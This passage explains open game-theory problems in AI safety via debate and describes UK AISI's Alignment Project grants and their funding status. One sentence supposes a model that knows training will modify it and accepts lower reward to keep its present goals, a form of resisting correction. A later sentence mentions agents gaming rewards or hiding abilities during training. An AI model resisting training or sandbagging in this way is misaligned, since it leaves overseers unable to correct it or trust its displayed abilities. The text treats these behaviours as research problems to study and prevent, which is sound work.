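The open problems in game theory concern whether equilibrium is the right prediction. One problem in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is how debate changes if a model knows that training will modify it and wants to avoid that. Such a model might accept a lower reward now to keep its present goals, so a payoff table based only on the judge's verdicts would describe the wrong game. Other questions are whether different models of limited reasoning lead to different equilibria, and which notion of equilibrium suits AI systems that can make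 binding commitments to each other. UK AISI's reinforcement-learning agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, seeks proofs of when agents cannot game their rewards or hide their abilities during training.

In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and total funding of £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them in detail. In the one closest to the convergence problem, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser designed to reach different solutions with known probabilities. That could make training outcomes easier to predict, though in a debate each player's objective also changes as its opponent learns. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what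 the systems should remember. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

According to the announcement, a second round of applications would follow in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.
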